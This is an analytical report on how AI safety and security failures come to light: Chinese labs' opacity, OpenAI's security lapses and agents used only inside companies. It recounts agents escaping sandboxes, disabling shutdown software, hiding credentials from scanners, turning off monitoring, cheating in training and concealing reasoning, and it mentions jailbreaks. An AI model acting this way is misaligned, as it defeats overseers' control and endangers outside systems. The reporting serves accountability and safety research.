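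State-linked testers also know things that the public doesn't. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai's parent Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but published most of the results without naming the models, so readers often can't tell which companies made the high-risk ones.

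Reporting to the authorities may also make victims less likely to disclose incidents themselves, which is how OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public. A Chinese company that discovered a rival's agent on its servers would have to tell the authorities if the incident was serious, but could decide not to tell anyone else.

Chinese employees have little formal protection from their employers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored at or near zero for their whistleblowing policies, and Colville says that many Chinese developers have no such policy. The importance of these policies is easy to overstate, because the American insiders' stories mostly became public through newspapers that were free to print them. Chinese employees would need to find a reporter willing and able to publish a damaging story about a company the state regards as a national asset.

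Colville also cites a well-documented decline under Xi Jinping in public information about emergencies. But China does not censor all discussion of AI safety. Chinese institutions published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a Concordia AI database cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Concordia AI also runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and in August 2026 it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold. On 30 September Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety, warned in a Communist Party newspaper of an AI "Chernobyl moment" if the world continued to "cover up problems with information silos".

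Chinese researchers can say publicly that AI models are dangerous, and even that particular Chinese models behave badly. But the public record lacks an account of a named company neglecting its duties that identifies the managers who made that decision.

Foreign reporters have trouble filling that gap. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, Colville describes nine days of visits in 2026 to companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud, and warns that his sources were doing their best to make a good impression. The Beijing News, which covered the trip, quoted one of those sources calling it a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not answer Reuters' requests for comment on its review.

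Language adds to the difficulty. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that Chinese work on AI systems that improve themselves is further along than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. A reporter who searches for translations of the English terms would miss it. Inattention also explains some of the gap. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, says that a large Chinese company has an agent read American debates on AI safety every day, while no American news outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university.

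### Do Chinese insiders ever speak?

In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long account in Chinese on GitHub. The author alleged that colleagues had taken models from competitors, including Alibaba's Qwen, and passed them off as Huawei's own. According to an earlier outside analysis, one Pangu model looked suspiciously like one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model. The account's detail about life on the team persuaded many readers, but because the author was anonymous, outsiders could not confirm that it came from an insider.

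If the account is true, Huawei misled its customers about where a model came from, which isn't a safety shortfall in the sense used here. But the post shows that someone at a large Chinese company, or someone who knew it well, was willing to accuse it publicly and could do so on a foreign website without a journalist. The author was angry that honest engineers had lost credit for their work, a grievance that most engineers would recognise and that might lead a Chinese insider to speak.

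Fewer employees at Chinese developers are likely to complain about a skipped safety test. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of its own. Employees hired to satisfy a regulator are less likely to be outraged when the company skips a test the regulator never required. xAI, which is based in a country with a free press, also had few employees in a position to notice what the company had left undone.

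Other Chinese insiders have spoken with their employers' apparent consent. Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without being instructed to, and had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and there was no evidence that the agent had established itself on the outside machine. The press reported this in March 2026. DeepSeek disclosed its agents' forged requests in the same way in September. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder and chief executive, co-wrote a recent DeepSeek paper that calls agent behaviour "untrustworthy".

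The twenty failures counted earlier leave out ROME and DeepSeek's admission, though both fit the rule for inclusion because an agent did something nobody had authorised and its developers said so. Adding them would give Chinese developers three of 22 cases, one made public by an outside tester and two by the companies themselves. The omission is a small example of how English-language coverage shapes a list. Both cases were reported in technical papers, where a reader had to look for them, while OpenAI published its six incidents on a single day to reporters who were waiting for them.

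Reuters also spoke to people with close knowledge of Chinese laboratories, two of whom, unnamed, discussed companies including Alibaba and Z.ai. Neither Reuters nor Colville's survey found an employee who had exposed a safety failure against the company's wishes. Reuters notes that Chinese companies have not faced the calls from whistleblowing staff and senior executives that American ones have.

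### What outsiders can test for themselves

In one respect, Chinese developers are easier to examine than OpenAI or Anthropic, because many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can download these models and test them, and the developer can't refuse or cut off access partway through.

In 2025, staff at the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, used simple jailbreaks to get accurate instructions for making explosives, poisons and fentanyl from DeepSeek-R1, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* They got similar results from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. It took them about five minutes. When they tried one of the prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed their accounts. They ran some of the tests on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's additional "risk control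 system" was presumably active. DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. If DeepSeek knew this figure when it released the model, it arguably fell short of what people could reasonably expect, and this failure became public without an insider revealing it.

Some of the testers are Chinese. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun used the public API, which any customer can pay to use, and said that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when explicitly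 told to allow shutdown. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. It did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models on several measures.

The gap between 39% and 2% shows how much a test's wording can affect its result. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to know it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Chinese models are not unusual in this. In tests by Neo Research, reported in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest for recognising evaluations, at nearly 80%.

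In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security ran the most widely reported outside test of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. A Korea Times column describes the model as exploiting a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run it. Colville adds that Frontier Security had misconfigured the sandbox, so the model could reach a list of selected websites, and that K3 went straight to GitHub. The test shows that K3 will use access left open by mistake, but not whether Moonshot makes such mistakes when it trains or tests its models, which is the question that matters for judging Moonshot.

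Tests of released models can't show which checks a company skipped, what its staff warned about, whether an intruder copied its files or what its agents did during training. All the OpenAI failures that insiders exposed were of this kind. For example, testing GPT-4 would not have revealed that OpenAI's safety team had received a fraction of its promised computing power. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* could not establish whether DeepSeek had tested V3.2 for safety at all, even though the model was openly available.

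Even this access may shrink. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, with AI among the main targets, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The draft does not make clear what counts as exporting a model. Concordia AI concluded that the rules would not end open releases, but the government could still hold back the most capable models, whose failures would matter most.

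### Have there been fewer serious incidents?

Chinese developers may also have had fewer serious incidents to hide. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September 2026 that they might need to "speed up their pace" to reach a level where they could "also feel the risks" seen in America. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research partly agrees. He told Reuters that the Chinese examples were the same warning signs that American companies were seeing, but in less capable systems, and were not particularly dangerous yet.

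Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that a new model from Z.ai, GLM-5.2, could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In July, officials at China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months, as the US made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and American companies made it harder to learn from their models' outputs.

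Anthropic's models first broke into outside organisations in April 2026. If Chinese models are three to nine months behind, as these estimates suggest, they reached the same level roughly between July 2026 and January 2027. Xu's explanation therefore accounts well for the absence of break-ins by Chinese models before the summer of 2026, but it gets weaker with each month after that.

Several of the American break-ins didn't take great ability. Google's model got into one company by guessing a password, and a model nine months behind could probably have done the same, given the same chance. Chinese models may have had fewer chances. Chinese developers publish almost nothing about tests of dangerous capabilities. If that is because they run few hacking exercises, their agents have had fewer opportunities to escape from one, and the developers would have cleaner records because they had done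 less safety work.

Chinese secrecy is least able to hide break-ins at foreign companies. A firm in California can report an intruder to the press whatever Chinese law says, and GitHub, where many of these agents look for answers, is American. The lack of any such report is therefore some evidence that Chinese developers' agents have not attacked a foreign company on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. This evidence is weakened by the fact that victims often can't tell who attacked them. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first that its intruders were OpenAI's agents. If the attacker used an openly released model, it is even harder to identify, since anyone could have been running the model. Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China programme on AI, told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had similar incidents.

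China's official reply to Western warnings mostly doesn't address whether a Chinese agent has ever broken out. Beijing has called some of the warnings "fearmongering", and Chinese researchers and state media argue that slowing the most advanced work would help American companies keep their lead. That may well be true. It also gives officials a reason to keep quiet about a breakout, because an admission would strengthen the case for a slowdown that they oppose. Several people at the Shanghai conference made a better argument to the Asia Society's visitors, that American limits on computing power leave Chinese companies with less of it for testing. This could mean that some of the missing safety results don't exist.

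Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the internet regulator said that recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", but did not say whether she meant American or Chinese companies. Two weeks later the regulator oversaw the release of a new safety framework, which lists risks such as agents deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities and exploiting weaknesses in isolated environments. According to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no binding duties tied to what a model can do.

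The same month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Earlier hotlines have not always worked. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Pentagon called on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. And if China did report an escaped agent through the new channel, the American government would have no obligation to publish the report.

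## Why do security weaknesses rarely come out?

American insiders have told reporters a lot about broken promises and rushed tests, but much less about how well their employers protect their technology. Only one of the nine insider cases in the table, the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, concerns security. None of the twenty cases involves a stolen model.

### What a developer has to guard

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is its model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

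Training methods are harder to keep secret. A technique that halves the cost of training may fit on a page of notes, or an engineer may remember it after changing jobs, and traces of it turn up in code, documents and chat messages.

Developers also run agents under test in sandboxes to contain them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from one. A badly built sandbox may also let people in. OpenAI's researchers often modified their sandboxes, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

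### Why nobody notices, or nobody tells

A developer may never learn that someone copied its model weights, whereas its managers know at once when it breaks a promise about computing power. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the only trace may be a line in an access log that nobody reads. Criminals who want a ransom announce themselves, but a spy agency has good reason to keep quiet, because a developer that learned of the theft would close the gap.

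The law rarely requires a company to disclose a security breach, even one it has noticed. European rules give companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, and every US state requires them to warn people whose personal information has leaked. Weights and training methods are not personal data, so these rules don't cover their theft. California's SB 53 does cover weights, but it requires companies to report unauthorised access to them only if it results in death or injury. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in November 2026, so this rule did not cover them, though it will if they go public as planned.

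Few employees see the most important defences. Many may know how long a safety test took, but probably only a handful know whether the servers holding the weights would stop a skilled attacker. Other weaknesses are visible to far more staff. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects they did not work on, so a large share of its engineers knew first-hand that access was loose. The public is therefore more likely to hear about loose access than about a flaw in the systems guarding the weights, even if the flaw matters more.

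An insider who sees a security flaw has a good reason to stay silent, since describing it publicly could help attackers exploit it. Security researchers usually deal with this by telling the company privately and publishing once it has fixed the problem. That works for a software bug but works badly for a complaint that managers neglect security, because the neglect may last for years and an insider who waits for it to end may wait indefinitely.

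### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs from a forum where staff discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April and informed the board, but they did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

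The New York Times published the story in July 2024, citing two people. By then the staff had known for fifteen months. The staff's silence suggests that having many witnesses is not enough to make a weakness public when each of them has reason to think the matter is closed, or that talking would only help the next intruder.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, had warned about this kind of theft. In 2023 he wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people who spoke to Reuters. He later said he had thought OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing weights or key training secrets. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he recalls that a few colleagues and managers read the memo and mostly found it helpful.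 After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. By his account, summarised in *openai 8 the right to warn*, the department called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him months later, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

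OpenAI denies this. Its spokeswoman said the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, "notably this incident", which she said the company had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined. Neither side has published the warning or the dismissal papers, so outsiders can be fairly sure that he wrote the memo but not that OpenAI fired him for it.

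The dates also conflict. Aschenbrenner places the incident a few weeks after his memo, but OpenAI places it before his first day. If both are right, they mean different incidents, and the public has never heard of the later one. Reuters treats them as the same incident. If that is correct, one side has the order wrong.

### What staff and hackers said in 2026

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, which are better evidence than most recollections because staff wrote them before the attack, without hindsight.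 However, the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, and people unhappy with the company presumably chose which messages to show. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously but needs to move faster.

Five people told Reuters that the complaints dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff had warned top managers and the board that foreign governments could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the shared store does not contain the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This last point is consistent with what the three people said, that OpenAI previously didn't review them regularly. According to one of Reuters'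 sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

The table of twenty failures omits both reports, although they meet its rule for inclusion. Adding them would raise OpenAI's count to thirteen of twenty-two and the number of insider cases about security from one to three. It would also show that insiders were still exposing failures in late 2026, a period for which the table lists no insider cases. Both reports appeared after the Hugging Face attack had drawn press attention to OpenAI's security, but the complaints were months or years old.

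In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach internal systems, including the shared code store. According to the fuller text of the New York Times article, published in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, OpenAI's security chief first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. A nonprofit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. OpenAI did not act on the report until a researcher contacted friends at the company. It then fixed the flaw, paid $500 and mentioned the flaw in its release notes without details.

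Researchers like these come closest to playing the role of a victim who speaks publicly, because public credit is part of their reward. However, they can only reveal weaknesses that outsiders can exploit. A firm that breaks into a code repository learns little about whether a trusted employee could steal the model weights.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached chat channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included business contacts and basic account records. On 3 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test OpenAI's defences, in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI also raised its maximum reward for reported flaws to $172,000, which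 should help it learn of more flaws and may lead to more of them becoming public.

### The bugged conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where it had been installed about two days earlier. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to intercept conversations. The company's leaders often discussed unreleased research and dealings with the government in that room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no security camera when the device was installed, and OpenAI said it had evidence of plans to place more devices elsewhere in the building, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference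 room* (2026).

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, the Wall Street Journal reported. The complaint does not accuse him of spying for anyone. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him, but in a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, advance his own business prospects, or both. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI says it has "no indications" that he improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data, but a skilled thief would try to leave no traces.

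The public learned of the recorder within two weeks. This time OpenAI called the FBI, which made an arrest, and a court unsealed the complaint. The case also reflected well on the company, which said its own AI had helped identify the culprit. Another arrest, in March 2024, revealed that a former Google employee had stolen thousands of pages of AI secrets on behalf of China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The public mostly hears of thieves who worked at the company under their own names and got caught. A hacker in another country whom nobody can arrest leaves no court record, and in 2023 OpenAI did not even report its intruder to the police.

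### What developers disclose, and who has checked

Companies say more about security than they used to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a stricter standard for protecting the model's weights, with more than a hundred controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The law also lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

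Outsiders have checked very little of AI developers' security. OpenAI and Anthropic have the kind of audit reports that business customers ask for, but these mainly cover the services that handle customer data. Hacktron and Cathedral tested particular ways of breaking in. METR's inquiry after the Hugging Face attack covered what the agents had done. No auditor has published a conclusion on whether any frontier developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights.

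Safety ratings reveal little about security weaknesses. Security is not among the six areas of the Future of Life Institute's index that NDTV lists, though those areas may partly cover it. A newer ranking by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much it would cost an attacker to get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Despite having "security" in its title, it doesn't measure how well developers guard their models' weights. FAR.AI tested four released models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, whereas breaking those on xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

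The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, and it can now request information from developers and fine those that refuse or mislead it. The act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so regulators may learn a good deal but make almost none of it public.

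### How much of the secrecy is justified?

OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and there is no reason to doubt it. Publishing which room lacks a camera, or which tool nobody has reviewed, would immediately help an attacker. Even a published ranking of developers by the strength of their defences could show thieves the easiest target.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers does not cover everything that companies keep quiet. OpenAI executives reportedly explained their silence in 2023 by saying that no customer data had been taken, not that disclosure would help attackers. Once OpenAI had shut the intruder out, a short public notice would have taught other hackers very little, but the board's critics, the government and rival developers would have learned that someone had read the company's technical discussions.

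Security measures can also hide failures unrelated to security. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, which is what its worried staff wanted. But an engineer who can no longer open other teams' documents is less likely to learn that a team never got its promised computing power. Investigators looking for spies also look for journalists' sources, as in the inquiry before the October dismissals. A developer that tightens its security may therefore seem to behave better simply because fewer employees can see what it does.

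Companies could make some facts about their security public with little risk. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels, from defences that stop amateurs to those that could hold off the most capable states. A company could say which level it claims to meet without revealing how it does so.

| Fact | What outsiders would learn | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
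| Level of protection claimed, and against whom | Whether the defences suit the danger of the model | Small |
| Who audited it, when, and which systems they covered | Whether anyone independent has looked | Small |
| Whether it passed | Whether the claim is true | Some, until the company fixes the faults |
| Number of past intrusions, after a delay | Whether the defences work in practice | Small once the company has closed the gap |
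| How the controls work, and which flaws remain | Whether experts would agree with the auditor | Large |

The pass or fail result is the hardest of these to settle, because publishing a failure invites attacks. Delaying publication by some months would give the company time to fix the faults first. Publication would have to be compulsory, with the same delay for every company. If developers could choose whether to publish, outsiders would see mostly passes, and could not tell whether a company with no published result had failed its audit or never had one.

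## What is known about models used only inside the companies?

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, before or without public release. Sources for a November 2026 Axios report on staff fears said that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models much more capable than the ones they sell, according to Infobae's summary, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

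Much of these models' work is on AI itself. In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their strongest coding models as "building themselves", meaning loosely that the models write code and run experiments for their successors. The nonprofit METR studied agents inside four companies in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement or stealth.

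An agent used inside an AI company can reach things that a public chatbot can't. It runs on the company's own computers, often with an employee's permissions, and may go on working for days with nobody watching each step.

### Why the usual exposure routes fail

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which critics can compare with its promises. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI disputed this. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had released the model and published its risk rating. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own engineers, there would have been no system card to check.

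Models used only inside a company also harm fewer outsiders, and it was outside victims who exposed the break-ins at Hugging Face and RubyGems. An agent that turns off its monitoring, deletes a colleague's work or lies about its results harms nobody outside the company, so nobody outside has a reason to investigate.

Insiders are better placed to notice an internal model's misbehavior than a security failure, because anyone who uses an internal agent may see it misbehave. But each user sees only their own sessions, and one odd session looks like a bug. Only the staff who read the monitoring records could tell whether it was part of a pattern.

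### What the companies have disclosed

The most detailed account of a model misbehaving in internal use comes from the company that built it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had given to a limited number of staff. Earlier models tended to stop when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it was working on a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model quickly. The benchmark's instructions called for results to be posted on GitHub, but OpenAI had told the model to post them only on Slack, the company's internal chat system. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

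The conflicting instructions partly explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it broke through a barrier to get there. In another case it disguised a login credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then let a limited group use the model again.

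Outsiders had already seen part of this. Other contestants found the GitHub post before OpenAI closed it, and six later record entries cited it, including one from an Anthropic model that another company was testing. These outsiders could see a clever training method, but only OpenAI could know that its model had escaped a sandbox to publish it. The table of twenty failures omits this case, although it meets the table's rule for inclusion.

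OpenAI did not say how many employees had used the model, how often it had misbehaved or on what date access stopped. To check the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of past sessions. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" bad actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gave no figures. OpenAI itself decided what counted as low severity, and it included a failed attempt to get into computers assigned to other employees.

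OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The next day it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both statements may be accurate, since the first covered only one model in limited internal use. But a reader on 20 July would have thought OpenAI was containing its agents much better than it was.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic also published a report that month on incidents with its own models, which had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and got around limits on data and tools. Anthropic described the effects as limited and said that no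 customer data or internal systems were involved, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026).

In each of these cases the company chose what to publish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks OpenAI has published too little, and on 16 November he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The table describes only twelve incidents involving OpenAI's models, even counting separately the six it published in September. No court has tested the state's claims, and the 80 may include trivial cases. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major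 laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published.

### Were the safeguards switched on?

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September that developers often run their most powerful models internally without key protections. Chan said that models nobody outside the company has seen "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said this may have been a factor in some of the recent incidents but did not name one.

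Chan had just led a paper on automated AI research whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so he knows people who would know about the companies' internal models. But he seems to have reasoned largely from the published incidents, so his statement should not count as separate evidence.

OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said that its models lacked the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three organisations during tests. There is a good reason to remove the filters when testing how well a model can hack, since a filter that refuses hacking requests would hide the model's ability. But that reason doesn't justify leaving out the monitoring that would have alerted staff when the model had reached the real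 internet.

It remains unclear how often models run without safeguards in everyday internal work, as opposed to hacking tests. OpenAI's July account suggests that the company had some monitoring during ordinary use, but not enough for a model this persistent. Nobody has published comparable detail about everyday use at Google, Meta or xAI.

### The Axios report of November 2026

The Axios report of 24 November is the broadest insider account of unreleased models so far. Its sources said OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing three options: keeping the strongest models for internal use, offering limited versions to selected users, or stopping the training of new models. Ta Nea notes that none of these was an official decision.

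Some of what the sources said concerns things that staff have observed. They described models that concealed or misrepresented their reasoning, and models that got better at cheating as they became more capable, in training that rewards them for passing tests. Other evidence supports both claims. METR had concluded from its early 2026 study that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to, and OpenAI described the same kind of behaviour in July. Axios' sources went further, saying that controlling the models in tests had become difficult and, in the words of IBTimes UK, "at times, impossible". Outsiders can't judge how much that means without a named model, a date or a description of the test.

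Other statements in the report are predictions or opinions. One researcher expected that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. The employees' fears deserve attention because they come from people who work at the companies.

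Axios' sources number more than two dozen, but they may not be representative of companies that employ thousands, and the most worried people have the most reason to call a reporter. However, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed a public letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for controlling the speed of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Pachocki both signed. The letter didn't call for a pause, but it makes Axios' sources hard to dismiss as a disgruntled fringe.

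Neither company denied the substance. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. It had said on 18 November that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and now wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold a model back even if doing so had drawbacks. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These replies are promises or general statements, and no outsider has confirmed how OpenAI's new requirements work.

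### What outsiders with access have seen

A few outsiders have looked inside. The table sets out the main arrangements. A dash marks something that public accounts leave open.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could examine | What was off limits | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Strongest internal models, information on internal use | — | A public report |
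| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | — | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Findings, subject to narrow redactions that METR may challenge |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Slack, free conversation with other staff | Two reports, with confidential material removed |
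| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, tests of model behaviour | Slack | Nothing about internal-only models |

METR's early 2026 study is the only one of these that compared companies, and the companies also told METR privately about some incidents. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

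Google and Meta took part in METR's study, which is close to the only outside evidence on how agents behave inside those two companies. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors were not reading the researcher's notes, and METR thought they would have caught the plan almost at once if they had been. METR therefore judged that current models, whose written reasoning the company can read, would find the monitors very hard to beat.

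That judgement depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning. When METR did the study, it had information about the companies' designs and concluded that their best models could not reason at length without doing so. By November, Axios' sources were saying that the most advanced systems showed less of their reasoning. The October agreement with Anthropic puts model architecture off limits because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times. METR may therefore find it harder to check whether its reassuring conclusion still holds, unless Anthropic provides the information another way.

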